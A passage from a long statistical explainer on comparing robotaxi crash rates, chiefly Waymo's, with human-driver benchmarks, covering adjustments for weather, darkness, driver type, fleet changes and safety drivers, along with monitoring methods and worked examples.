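| Light, including dawn and dusk | 38 | 0.76 | 2.89 | 0.26 |

If the shares of wet miles differ, the ratio must be multiplied by the human share and divided by the fleet's share. Waymo's cars would be as likely as people to crash on wet roads if their share of wet miles were only a fifth of the human share. But two crashes are too few for a reliable estimate. The 95% interval for the wet ratio runs from 0.02 to 0.72, and at the upper end the crash rates would be equal if the cars' share of wet miles were about 28% lower than the human share.

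Darkness is easier to assess, because the hours of driving give a rough idea of the miles. In the San Francisco data that Chen and colleagues used, people drove 27% of their miles between 6:30 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo's cars drove 46%. If those hours stand in for darkness in all four cities, the ratio is 0.48 × 27 ÷ 46 = 0.28 in the dark and 0.36 in the light. These ratios give no sign that Waymo's cars handle darkness badly, but there are too few crashes to show that they do better in the dark than in the light. The institute counted dawn and dusk as light, and a study that matched individual crashes found relatively more self-driving crashes at those times.

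The matched weather studies cannot measure the effect of darkness on human drivers, because they compare the same hour at the same time of year, when it is equally dark in both periods. Measuring that effect would require a different design, such as comparing the same clock hour in the weeks before and after the clocks change. Comparing noon with midnight would mix the effect of darkness with the effects of drinking, tiredness and lighter traffic.

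### What weather can and cannot explain

Even without mileage by weather, an analyst can estimate how much the benchmark would fall if it left out bad weather altogether. If *m* is the share of human miles in bad weather and *k* is the crash risk there as a multiple of the risk in good weather:

**Fall in the benchmark = m × (k − 1) ÷ (1 + m × (k − 1))**

If 5% of human miles are on wet roads, at 1.5 times the dry crash risk, excluding those miles lowers the human crash rate by 0.025 ÷ 1.025, or about 2.4%. For a fleet that never drove on wet roads, this adjustment would raise a fleet-to-human crash rate ratio of 0.32 to 0.33.

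Leaving out bad weather can lower the benchmark by no more than the share of crashes that happened in bad weather, a limit that can be calculated without mileage data. Removing those crashes lowers the benchmark by that share, and removing the miles driven in bad weather can only raise it. In the institute's four urban areas, 4.9% of human crashes happened on wet roads. Even if people drove almost no miles on wet roads, removing those crashes would lower the benchmark by only 4.9% and raise the ratio to 0.34.

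The limit depends on the accuracy of police records. Black and Villarini, in *Effects of methodological decisions on rainfall-related crash relative risk estimates*, found that using the weather and road conditions in crash reports gives lower estimates of the risk from rain than the standard method does, possibly because officers fail to record some wet conditions. But even if the true share of crashes on wet roads were twice the recorded share, the ratio would rise only to 0.36, so human crashes on wet roads cannot explain a 68% reduction in these mostly dry cities.

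Snow could matter much more. If 15% of human miles are on snow, at twice the usual risk, excluding those miles lowers the human benchmark by 13%. A fleet that stops whenever it snows and has a crash rate 20% below the overall human rate is then only 8% below the adjusted benchmark (0.80 ÷ 0.87 = 0.92). Excluding snowstorms would lower the benchmark by almost as much, about 12%, if just 1% of miles carried the 14-fold risk reported for snowstorms on Interstates.

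Nationally, 21% of crashes from 2010 to 2014 happened in bad weather or on a wet, snowy or icy road, and the share rose to 37% in winter, according to AAA Foundation's *Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths in Relation to Weather Conditions*. At the winter share, the largest possible correction would turn an apparent 30% advantage into a deficit. Waymo would keep an advantage, because its crash-rate ratio of 0.32 would rise to at most 0.51. The limit could be higher in a city with harsher winters than the national average.

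These corrections adjust only the human benchmark. They do not show how a fleet would drive in the weather it avoids, and a fleet's record in Phoenix is little help in predicting its crashes in a snowy city.

### Making the adjustment

A proper adjustment needs hourly weather data for every part of the city, matched to both the fleet's trips and human traffic. Radar suits this better than the nearest weather station. Stations are often at airports, and Waymo (2022) notes that one in Santa Clara County is on a mountain at 3,553 feet, above most of the Bay Area's clouds. The radar data that Stevens and colleagues used estimate rainfall every five minutes in cells about a kilometre across.

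The analyst would first classify each cell and hour by the rain or snow falling. Roads that are still wet after rain need their own category, because earlier research found that the risk drops sharply once the rain stops. The analyst can determine whether it was light or dark by calculating the sun's position from the date, time and place.

The operator would then match its trip logs to these categories to find its miles in each. For human drivers, the analyst would do the same with hourly traffic counts, scaled to the official mileage total. The counts must come from the actual dates, because a typical daily pattern would miss the drop in traffic when people stay home during a storm. That would overstate the human miles and make the storm look safer than it was.

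Weather for both self-driving and human-driven crashes should come from the same radar data as weather for miles, so that "heavy rain" is defined the same way for crashes and miles. Hourly weather categories are precise enough because officers probably estimate crash times. Stevens and colleagues noticed that recorded times cluster at the hour and half-hour.

After that, the calculation is ordinary standardisation. In this invented county, the human crash rate is 1.3 times the dry rate in light rain and 2.5 times the dry rate in heavy rain. Miles are in millions.

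| Weather | Human miles | Human crashes | Human rate per million miles | Fleet miles | Expected fleet crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 940 | 3,760 | 4.0 | 97.5 | 390.0 |
| Light rain | 50 | 260 | 5.2 | 2.4 | 12.5 |
| Heavy rain | 10 | 100 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| All | 1,000 | 4,120 | 4.12 | 100.0 | 403.5 |

The benchmark falls from 4.12 to 4.03, or about 2%. The adjustment accounts for pauses automatically, because hours in which the fleet drove no miles get zero weight. In a real comparison, the analyst would also split each row by place and time of day, because the effect of rain differs between a busy afternoon and a night with little traffic.

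The heavy-rain row contains too few miles to judge the fleet in heavy rain. Human drivers would be expected to have one crash over those miles, so zero crashes by the fleet would be weak evidence of safety. Reaching four expected crashes would take 400,000 miles in heavy rain, or 400 million miles in total if heavy rain stays the same share of the fleet's driving.

Without an operator's trip logs, outsiders can at least remove from the benchmark the days on which a service is known to have stopped. Crash records include the date, and traffic counters measure how much people drove. If a service closed for ten full days a year, and people drove as much as usual on those days but crashed 2.5 times as often per mile, removing those days would lower the benchmark by about 4%.

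## Choosing which human drivers and vehicles to compare with

Matching human miles by place, hour and weather doesn't account for who was driving or what they drove. A county's crash rate includes drunk drivers as well as careful ones, and old cars as well as new ones with automatic emergency braking. Which of them belong in the benchmark depends on the question. A city that wants fewer people hurt should compare a fleet with everyone on its roads, because that is the traffic it has now. A regulator who wants to know whether the software drives competently needs to compare it with a competent human. Someone choosing between a robotaxi and an Uber needs the crash rate for Uber drivers, and someone about to buy a new car needs the rate for new cars.

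### All drivers

Most published comparisons use all drivers in the area as the benchmark. Waymo says on its hub that it wants to measure its effect on the "status quo", as researchers did with earlier technologies such as electronic stability control. Data for this benchmark are also the easiest to get, since police crash records and official mileage cover nearly the whole country. Teoh and colleagues chose the same kind of benchmark, partly because it is quick to calculate. They note that it reflects how people actually drive, including impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, rather than how well a person could drive. They consider it legitimate to compare with either standard, but add that a crash rate lower than that of human drivers does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

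Companies often call this benchmark "the average human driver", a phrase that is easy to misread. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes Waymo's claim that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits crashes with serious injuries, which are 95% below the benchmark, but injury crashes of all kinds are only 82% below it, or between five and six times fewer.

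The figure is also an average over miles, so a minority of bad drivers can pull it well above a typical driver's rate. Suppose 90 drivers in 100 have two crashes per million miles, the other ten have 20, and all drive the same distance. The average is 3.8. A fleet with a rate of 3.0 would be 21% below the average but would still crash 50% more often than nine drivers in ten.

Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, considered ranking drivers instead, so that a fleet could aim for a target such as the 99th percentile, but the data don't allow it. The largest US study to record ordinary drivers with in-car cameras had 1,148 crashes among 3,546 people, so at least two-thirds of them had no crashes, and a fleet would also need to have none to match the best 1%.

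### Sober and attentive drivers

Goodall argues that a self-driving vehicle should do better than the average, because the average includes illegal driving. A vehicle that only matches it is "somewhere between drunk and sober". The safety researcher Philip Koopman has proposed a related test for legal liability, based on whether an attentive and unimpaired "reasonable human driver" would have resolved the situation. Chen and Shladover (2024) describe this test in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, but found it unclear how anyone would apply it in practice.

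Calculating a crash rate for such drivers requires their mileage, but official statistics do not record how many miles people drive while sober or attentive. Goodall therefore used the in-car camera study, in which analysts watched 905 crashes and 19,732 short samples of ordinary driving and noted whether the driver was impaired or distracted. Drivers were distracted in 51.9% of the ordinary samples and 68.3% of the crashes. Undistracted drivers therefore accounted for 48.1% of the driving but 31.7% of the crashes, so their crash rate was about two-thirds of the average (0.317 ÷ 0.481 = 0.66).

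| Drivers | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| All | 20.2 |
| Sober | 20.1 |
| Rested | 20.1 |
| Not impaired in any way | 19.5 |
| Cautious | 14.8 |
| Attentive | 13.5 |
| Sober, rested, cautious and attentive | 13.5 |
| With a child in the rear seat | 6.7 |

The rates are high because they include low-speed bumps that did no damage. Attention accounts for nearly all of the 33% gap between the average driver and Goodall's "model" driver. Alcohol accounts for almost none, so the average driver's crash rate in this data is very close to a sober driver's. But the drivers in the study were filmed and may have drunk less than other people, and alcohol almost certainly matters more in severe crashes than in minor ones. Goodall applied the same 33% to deaths, which probably makes the benchmark for fatal crashes too lenient.

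If we take the one-third lower benchmark at face value, the insurance institute's ratio for Waymo would rise from 0.32 to 0.48, and Waymo's own figure for the reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 73%.

A simulation can compare drivers without mileage data. Waymo (2022) built a model, called NIEON, of a driver who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo put the model into reconstructions of real crashes, as the driver responding to someone else's mistake, and compared it with its own software in the same position. Waymo concedes that a driver this consistent "simply does not exist in the human population", so the standard is strict. But the comparison covers only the situations Waymo chose to simulate, depends on its assumptions about how fast such a driver would react, and doesn't produce a crash rate per mile.

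After one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica, Waymo used the model to defend its record, arguing that an attentive human would probably have hit the child at a higher speed. Blogshop's *Waymo Says It Built A Better Benchmark For Comparing Robotaxis To Humans*, an undated repost, reports this argument and describes a newer, more realistic model called the Reference Driver.

### Ride-hail drivers

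The closest human counterpart to a robotaxi is a ride-hail driver, who works on the same streets and also drives where passengers want to go. Ride-hail companies publish little about their crashes, so Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, paid for a benchmark. Carol Flannagan and colleagues at the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI) published it as a white paper in 2023. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) describes the aim as estimating a crash rate for ride-hail driving in a dense, low-speed city, which national data could not provide.

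Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* reports 64.9 crashes per million miles for ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, recorded between 2016 and 2018 on roads with speed limits of up to about 35 mph. The rate comes from 5.6 million miles driven by two overlapping groups of cars. The University of Michigan followed 1,149 cars with sensors that detected impacts, and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute followed 89 with more precise instruments. Kusano and colleagues tried this rate as one of their benchmarks for minor crashes.

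That is higher than the rate in either group, 36.2 for Michigan and 50.5 for Virginia Tech. It can be higher than both because Cruise built a statistical model to correct for crashes that one method or the other had missed, using the cars that both institutes followed. The method is like having two proofreaders check the same page. If each finds ten errors and only five are the same, each has missed about half, and the page probably contains 20 (10 × 10 ÷ 5).

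Missed matches make the estimate too high. If both proofreaders found one more error in common but described it so differently that nobody noticed, there were really six matches, and the estimate falls to about 17. Chen and Shladover raise this objection to the Cruise benchmark, arguing that crashes that did not quite line up in the two datasets may have been the same crash. They also object that the researchers first found a rate for a small part of the city, in which they had high confidence, but then used a different, higher rate for the whole city. Both problems would make human drivers look worse.

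Cruise also published a rate for more serious crashes, mostly those with an impact of 5 mph or more. It was 11.8 per million miles, based on 66 crashes. The two methods agreed on these crashes, so this rate is the more trustworthy of the two.

Cruise's third figure, for crashes in which the human driver was mainly responsible, has much weaker support. The company halved 64.9, assuming that one of the two drivers in a typical crash is to blame. In Uber's reports to California's utilities regulator, the Uber driver was mainly responsible in 23% of crashes, or at most 45% counting every undetermined case as the driver's fault.

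In work funded by California's motor vehicle department, Chen and Shladover used those Uber reports to build a benchmark from far more driving. They divided Uber's 2,158 reported crashes in San Francisco in 2020 by 139 million miles and compared that rate with those of the city's self-driving fleets. The table combines their two figures for Cruise.

| Vehicles in San Francisco | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
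|---|---|---|---|
| Uber drivers, 2020 | 139.0 | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Self-driving test cars with a safety driver, 2020–2022 | 9.2 | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless, 2022–2023 | 1.0 | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, 2022–2023 | 0.7 | 44 | 60.5 |

Cruise's driverless cars crashed 7% less often than ride-hail drivers by the Michigan benchmark, but almost four times as often by the Uber benchmark. Cruise had earlier advertised 65% fewer collisions over its first million driverless miles. Waymo's rate is too close to Uber's to tell them apart, because Waymo's 14 crashes are consistent with a true rate of about 8 to 24 per million miles.

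The true crash rate for ride-hail drivers is probably between 15.5 and 64.9 per million miles. Uber drivers can leave minor crashes unreported, while the robotaxi companies had to report every crash, so 15.5 is likely too low for this comparison. A smaller error raises the figure, because Chen and Shladover counted all Uber crashes in the city but only the miles of trips that both began and ended there, which leaves out the city miles of a trip to the airport. The data are also from the first year of the pandemic.

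Ride-hail drivers are not a sample of good drivers either. Chen and Shladover point out that they are younger than the general population, more often male, and on the road for longer hours. A fleet with a lower crash rate than theirs improves on the service it replaces, but may not drive better than the average resident. The comparison is hard to update because Uber and Lyft have since had most of their data redacted. Waymo says its hub has no ride-hail benchmark because there is too little public data.

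### Newer cars, measured by insurance claims

Insurers know the model year of every car they cover, so they can compare a fleet with people driving newer cars. Swiss Re, which insures other insurers, worked with Waymo's staff to make this comparison for 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities, up to July 2024. They counted liability claims, which other people make against a vehicle's insurer for damage or injury they blame on that vehicle, so the count usually leaves out crashes in which someone rear-ends a robotaxi.

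NBC Bay Area reported the counts, and Waymo (2024) the comparison with newer cars, meaning model years 2018 to 2021.

| Claims | Waymo | Expected from all drivers | Reduction against all drivers | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | 92% | 90% |

The newer-car benchmark is about a fifth lower than the one for all drivers, even though the two reductions are similar and NetChoice, a technology industry group, told legislators that the gap "barely narrowed". If nine claims are 86% below the newer-car benchmark, that benchmark is about 64 claims, or 18% fewer than all drivers had. For injuries, it is about 20 claims, or 23% fewer. Lowering the benchmark by a fifth barely changes a reduction of 90%, but it turns 10% fewer claims than all drivers into roughly 12% more than people in newer cars.

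NetChoice also described the newer cars as the safest that people drive. Swiss Re selected them by age, not by equipment or safety record, and the newest are now about five years old. People who buy new cars may differ from those who drive old ones, so the 18% can't be attributed entirely to automatic braking.

To match location, the analysts calculated human claim rates by postal code and weighted them by Waymo's miles in each. This is a form of standardisation, but insurers record where a car is kept rather than where it crashes. Suppose people crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and residents of both areas drive half their miles downtown and half in the suburbs. Both postal codes then show a rate of four, so a fleet that drives only downtown is compared with a benchmark of four instead of six.

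The weighting also doesn't adjust for time of day, weather or road type. Insured drivers use freeways, where crashes are rarer, but Waymo's driverless cars did not, so the lack of a road-type adjustment makes the benchmark stricter on Waymo. Errors in the human mileage may instead favor Waymo. An earlier Swiss Re study of 3.8 million Waymo miles found 76% fewer property damage claims and no injury claims. It used the insurer's estimates of each customer's annual mileage, which Chen and Shladover thought might be inaccurate. Drivers have a reason to understate their mileage, because doing so can lower their premiums, and understated mileage would inflate human claim rates.

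The operator's reporting habits affect insurance claims less than crash reports, because the people on the other side of the crash decide whether to file. But a claim doesn't prove fault. Tilia Gode, Waymo's head of risk and insurance and one of the researchers, called claims "not a perfect metric" because insurers pay out for other reasons too. Some people may be more willing to claim against a large company than against a neighbour, and others may give up when the company has video of the crash. Injury claims can also arrive late, and Waymo published within five months of the last miles it counted. Two more injury claims would cut the 92% reduction to 85%.

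### Whether matching by hour goes too far

The choice of drivers also affects the adjustment for time of day. People crash more per mile late at night because of dark roads, drinking and tiredness. Self-driving vehicles also travel on dark roads, but their software doesn't drink or get tired. When analysts compare a fleet with the human crash rate at the same hour, all three factors raise the benchmark, so the fleet looks safer partly because some of the human drivers were drunk or tired.

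An invented example separates the two effects. Sober people have three crashes per million miles by day and four at night. Impaired people drive 5% of the night miles and have 44 crashes per million, which raises the overall night rate to 6.0. People drive 20% of their miles at night, while a self-driving fleet drives 40% of its miles then. The fleet has the same crash rates as sober people by day and at night, so its overall rate is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 3.4.

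| Human benchmark | Human rate | Fleet's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers, not matched by hour | 3.6 | 0.94 |
| All drivers, matched by hour | 4.2 | 0.81 |
| Sober drivers, not matched by hour | 3.2 | 1.07 |
| Sober drivers, matched by hour | 3.4 | 1.00 |

The ratio of 0.81 supports the claim that the fleet had 19% fewer crashes than local drivers would have had over the same hours. This comparison matters to a city, and never being drunk is a merit in a driver. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, made a similar comparison when he presented the institute's own result, calling the cars safer than human drivers, "who can be impaired or drowsy". But the 0.81 can't support a claim that the software drives better than a sober person. The right ratio for that claim is 1.00, because in the example the software drives exactly as well as a sober person.

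Even the city's benefit depends on whose driving the fleet replaces. If a drunk person takes a robotaxi home at night instead of driving, the expected crash rate for the trip falls from 44 per million miles to 4, but it doesn't change if that person would otherwise have taken a taxi with a sober driver.

The better way to avoid crediting the fleet for being sober is to match by hour and remove the impaired drivers. Skipping the matching gives 0.94, which is wrong for both purposes because it still includes the drunk drivers and ignores that the fleet drives more in the dark.

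A sober benchmark should exclude drunk drivers but keep the sober drivers they hit, because drunk drivers also hit robotaxis and those crashes remain in the fleet's count. If ten of 100 two-car crashes each involve one drunk driver, the benchmark should lose ten of the 200 crashed vehicles, not 20.

Waymo says it is hard to estimate either the crashes or the miles of impaired drivers locally. The miles matter less because, as with bad weather, removing these drivers can't lower the benchmark by more than their share of crashes. In the example, impaired drivers account for 21% of the crashes in the benchmark matched by hour, and removing their crashes and miles lowers it by 19%. Their share of crashes is the harder problem because police miss some impairment, especially fatigue.

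Researchers disagree about which way night driving biases a comparison. Waymo's staff treat it as a handicap that the comparison should adjust for in their cars' favor. Chen and Shladover list it as an advantage, because a car that drives at night meets fewer other road users. Both can be right if emptier streets make driving easier for a sober driver while alcohol makes the average human drive worse.

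Taxi drivers could help settle this, since they work at night and are mostly sober. In *Urban Taxi vs Non-taxi Crashes*, a study partly funded by General Motors, Misra, Leslie and Flannagan (2021) analysed 788,392 police-reported crashes in Chicago from 2005 to 2012. They estimated that the odds that a crashed vehicle was a taxi were 80% lower when the driver was under the influence of alcohol or drugs, but 65% higher on lit streets after dark than in daylight. The second figure doesn't account for mileage, so it may only mean that taxis do more of their driving at night. Combining the same records with taxi mileage by hour would show how much more dangerous the night is for drivers who haven't been drinking.

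Removing impaired drivers from the human benchmark would shrink Waymo's current advantage but not eliminate it. Even if they accounted for 30% of the injury crashes in the benchmark, Waymo's rate would still be at least 74% lower, compared with 82% lower when they are included.

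## Changes in the fleet: software, supervision and new territory

The human drivers in a benchmark change little from year to year, but a robotaxi fleet can change in a week. An operator's lifetime crash rate (all its crashes divided by all its miles) averages over old and new software, different car models, and cities added at different times, so the cars on the road today may have a quite different rate.

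Four kinds of change can move the rate, and each can do so alone. The table uses invented fleets.

| Change | What happens | Crashes per million miles before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| New software or hardware | An update prevents a fifth of crashes | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| No more safety drivers | The same software has 1.0 with a safety driver and 3.0 without, and half the miles become driverless | 1.0 | 2.0 |
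| New territory | Freeways, at 0.5, become 20% of the driving | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Growth | After 10 million miles at 6.0, the fleet drives 90 million at 2.0 | 6.0 (lifetime) | 2.4 (lifetime) |

Each change can also have the opposite effect. An update can introduce a fault, and a safety driver who takes over at the wrong moment can cause a crash that the software would have avoided. If the new territory were a dense city where the fleet had 5.5 crashes per million miles, the third rate would rise to 3.5. As the fleet grows, its lifetime rate moves towards the rate of its most recent miles, whether that is higher or lower. In the last row, the lifetime rate keeps falling for 90 million miles while the cars' actual rate stays at 2.0.

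A fleet often changes in several ways at once. Waymo's first driverless cars in Arizona were Chrysler Pacificas, which drove 909,000 miles in the suburb of Chandler before the company retired them in May 2023. The Jaguars that replaced them also cover downtown Phoenix and Scottsdale. Chen and colleagues found that matching the human benchmark to the streets each model drove raised it by 1% for the Pacificas and 14% for the Jaguars. If both models had crashed as often as human drivers on the same streets, the Jaguars would have had about 13% more crashes per mile than the Pacificas, and a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the new car look less safe.

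### Waymo's crashes in 2023 and 2024

In the insurance institute's study, Teoh and colleagues break down Waymo's driverless crashes by year. The expected crashes in the table are standardised by city and year.

| Year | Waymo miles (millions) | Police-reportable crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Expected crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.05 (0.08–17) | 1.4 | 0.69 |
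| 2022 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 (0–7.0) | 2.1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 9.1 | 16 | 1.75 (1.00–2.85) | 37 | 0.43 |
| 2024 | 40.0 | 47 | 1.18 (0.86–1.56) | 165 | 0.28 |

Because 80% of the miles date from 2024, the study's overall rate of 1.28 mostly describes that year's fleet.

From 2023 to 2024 the crash rate fell by 33%. The two years' intervals overlap, but that does not rule out a real change. An interval for the change itself is a better test, and it runs from a 62% fall to an 18% rise. The injury crash rate fell more steeply, from six crashes in 9.1 million miles to eight in 40.0 million. If the true rate had stayed the same, the chance of six or more of those 14 crashes occurring in 2023 would be only about 3%. This is some evidence of improvement, though it rests on very few crashes.

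The mix of cities also changed between 2023 and 2024. Phoenix's share of Waymo's miles fell from 71% to 52%, while San Francisco's rose from 27% to 34% and Los Angeles's from 2% to 13%. Waymo crashes more often per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, so this shift hid part of the improvement. With 2023's mix of cities, the 2024 rate would have been 1.08, 38% lower than in 2023.

The standardised ratio improves by 34%, from 0.43 to 0.28. Part of the improvement comes from the suspiciously low official mileage for Phoenix in 2024. It raises the human crash rate there from 4.56 to 5.55 per million miles, which makes Waymo look better by comparison.

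Using Phoenix's 2023 mileage for both years lowers the expected crashes in 2024 from 165 to 144 and raises the ratio to 0.33, a 24% improvement since 2023. San Francisco's official mileage jumped in the opposite direction, and undoing that change as well gives a ratio of 0.31, a 28% improvement. Waymo's cars probably did get better between the two years, but the estimated size of the improvement depends on mileage tables unrelated to Waymo.

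### How a lifetime rate hides a bad month

Waymo's lifetime rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles covers 271.3 million miles. If a faulty update had doubled the rate over the latest 21 million, those miles would have produced about 28 injury crashes instead of 14. The lifetime rate would have risen only to 0.72, and the advertised 82% reduction would have become 81%.

In general, if the crash rate changes by a factor *k* for the most recent share *s* of all miles:

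**New lifetime rate = old lifetime rate × (1 + s × (k − 1))**

Here *s* is 7.7% and *k* is 2, so the lifetime rate rises by 7.7%. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, so 21 million miles takes about five weeks. For the lifetime rate to rise by 20%, the doubled rate would have to last for about 63 million miles, or nearly four months. The lifetime rate responds more slowly to such changes as the fleet's total mileage grows.

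### Rolling windows

A rolling window counts only the crashes and miles from a recent period, such as the last three months. Waymo does not display such rates, but it keeps the data files from earlier releases and lists them in its release notes (Waymo, 2025). Outsiders can therefore calculate the rates by subtracting the crashes and miles in one release from those in the next.

The table does this with the totals for December 2025, March 2026 and June 2026. The crash counts are inferred from each city's mileage, benchmark and percentage reduction.

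| Period | Miles (millions) | Injury crashes | Per million miles (95% interval) | Airbag crashes | Per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2025 | 170.7 | 122 | 0.71 (0.59–0.85) | 48 | 0.28 |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 | 0.65 (0.44–0.94) | 17 | 0.38 |
| April to June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 | 0.53 (0.34–0.78) | 13 | 0.27 |

It leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) first included in the March figures. Subtracting the previous total from the March total would assign all of Atlanta's first 5.4 million miles to that quarter, although Waymo had been driving there for at least a year.

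Neither quarter shows any sign that safety got much worse. The airbag rate rose by about a third in the first quarter while the injury rate fell, but such disagreement is expected with counts this small.

The injury rate may be falling at least partly because the driving has become easier, and not only because the cars are improving. Waymo's human injury benchmark for San Francisco fell from 7.47 per million miles in the December release to 6.71 in June. If the human data behind it stayed the same, the miles that Waymo added there in those six months had a benchmark of only about 5.3, which would fit a spread into quieter places. Waymo may also have updated the human data, and the published rates aren't enough to separate the two effects.

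The choice changes the estimate for the latest quarter. With the June benchmarks, human drivers would have had about 181 injury crashes over the same miles, which makes Waymo's reduction 86%. Subtracting the expected crashes in the March release from those in the June release gives about 140 crashes and a reduction of 82%, the same as Waymo's reduction up to December.

Changes in definitions can also create false trends. In October 2024 Waymo began to count injuries that appeared only in a crash report's narrative, so an analysis that spans that date should apply one definition to all the individual cases. Since June 2025, the federal order has required reports of minor damage when the automated vehicle strikes another vehicle, but not necessarily when another vehicle strikes it. Waymo has therefore stopped comparing all property-damage crashes with a human benchmark. It expects the reporting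 change to have no effect on its injury and airbag figures.

### The cost of a shorter window

A crash rate calculated over a short window reflects changes sooner but is based on few crashes. The table shows how much driving an analyst would need for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in Waymo's injury crash rate, with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm if the rate hasn't changed.

| Rise in the injury crash rate | Miles needed (millions) | Time at 4 million miles a week |
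|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | 4 weeks |
| 50% | 58 | 15 weeks |
| 25% | 210 | 1 year |

Serious-injury crashes are far harder to monitor. Waymo has had three in 271.3 million miles, so detecting a doubling of the rate would take about a billion miles. Splitting the data by city multiplies the time needed, because each city has to reach the required mileage on its own.

Checking a window every week also creates false alarms, since each check is another chance for random variation to look like a fault. Sequential monitoring methods allow for this. A common one, the cumulative sum chart, keeps a running score. To watch for a doubling from 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, the analyst adds 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) for every injury crash, subtracts 0.67 for every million miles, and never lets the score fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the score reaches a chosen limit.

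With a limit of 5, a doubled crash rate would trigger the alarm after about 17 million miles on average, while an unchanged rate would cause a false alarm roughly once in a billion miles. A lower limit would give earlier warnings but more false alarms. The score should subtract the crashes expected for the fleet's current mix of roads, or a move into a dense city will look like a software problem.

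### Rates by software release

Counting crashes separately for each software release would answer the regulator's question most directly, but public data don't allow it. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Doyeon Jang found only three software versions listed in 648 federal crash records from June 2025 to April 2026, and about 99% of the records had the same version label. An operator may send out many updates under one label, and nobody outside the company knows how many miles the fleet drove on each update.

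Waymo says it pools crash data across software releases because recent miles make up most of the total and smaller subsets have less statistical power. It adds that researchers routinely pool different products, as in studies of automatic emergency braking that combine several manufacturers. Waymo tests each release before deployment and treats its crash statistics as a later check on that process.

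These are good reasons to use pooled data to estimate the technology's overall effect so far, but weaker reasons to publish only pooled results. In the four older cities, only 35% of the miles up to June 2026 were driven that year, so most of the record describes earlier cars. Low statistical power was a serious obstacle when Waymo had 7 million miles in total, but it now drives about 50 million a quarter, enough to detect a doubling in injury crashes. Waymo acknowledges that more mileage makes it possible to study shorter periods.

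The comparison with emergency braking is also limited, because a faulty robotaxi update can reach the whole fleet at once. The emergency braking studies average over many products that are on the road at the same time, and a fault in one affects only some of the cars.

### Miles with a safety driver

During testing, a trained person sits behind the wheel and takes over if the car seems about to make a mistake. The crashes this person prevents are not counted, so a low crash rate may reflect good software or an alert human.

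Suppose system A would crash ten times per million miles on its own, and its safety drivers prevent 90% of those crashes. System B would crash four times, and its safety drivers prevent 75%. Both would have one crash per million miles in testing, but without safety drivers, A would crash two and a half times as often as B.

Crash rates with and without a safety driver can differ widely. In the San Francisco figures from Chen and Shladover, supervised test cars had 15.7 crashes per million miles, while Cruise's driverless cars had 58.6 in their pilot phase and 63.9 after the company moved to full deployment. The supervised figure pools several companies, so it doesn't isolate the effect of removing Cruise's safety drivers, but it would have been a poor guide to Cruise's driverless crash rate.

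Waymo's record could mislead in the opposite direction. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) reports 63 crashes in 4.12 million miles by Waymo's test cars from 2015 to 2019, or 15 per million. The company's first million driverless miles in San Francisco had a rate of 14.1 per million. Years of software improvements may have made up for the absence of safety drivers. That is at least as likely as the drivers having made no difference, and the two sets of miles also come from different streets.

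The types of crash also differ between supervised and driverless cars. In the insurance institute's data, the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle in 4 of 53 police-reportable crashes with a safety driver on board (8%) and 17 of 105 driverless ones (16%). A safety driver can brake before the car hits something but can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. The counts are small enough that the difference could be due to chance.

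Teoh and colleagues counted a crash as automated if a safety driver took control just before impact. Their data therefore include crashes that safety drivers tried to prevent but omit the ones they succeeded in preventing. They also cite earlier studies, which found crash rates 64% and 55% below those of human drivers, as a sign that Waymo has remained as safe while growing. The 64% figure came from Google's test cars, which had people behind the wheel, so it is little evidence of whether the software alone was as safe then as it is now.

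Simulation can estimate which crashes safety drivers prevented. After a takeover, engineers replay the scene without the human's intervention to see whether the car would have crashed. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) adds these simulated collisions to the real ones over 6.1 million supervised miles. The Waymo car ran into the back of another vehicle only once, in a simulation where the other driver had cut in and immediately braked. These results are more informative than the raw crash rate from testing, but they depend on the company's assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted.

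An analyst should therefore separate supervised and driverless operation in both the crash count and the mileage. Counting supervised crashes but dividing by driverless miles alone overstates a fleet's crash rate. Of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes in the institute's data, 25 did not happen in driverless operation, and including them would have raised its rate from 1.28 to 1.78 per million miles. Combining both kinds of miles usually makes the driverless system look safer than it is, a problem that also affects Tesla's supervised robotaxis.

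Waymo's driverless cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so their crash rate reflects both the software and that support. If the fleet grew and each remote worker had to look after more cars, the rate could change even if the software stayed the same.

### Borrowing evidence for a new city

A fleet that enters a new city has no driverless record there, but an insurer has to set a price on the first day. Actuaries deal with thin records by credibility weighting, which blends a city's own crash rate with the average of all cities:

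**Estimate = Z × the city's own rate + (1 − Z) × the average rate**

The weight *Z* grows with the city's mileage. In the classic version, *Z* is the city's miles divided by the sum of those miles and a constant. The constant is larger when rates fluctuate a lot within cities and smaller when underlying rates differ more between cities. Jang's results imply a constant of about 56 million miles, so a city would need that much driving before its own record made up half of its estimate.

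| City | Crashes reported | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
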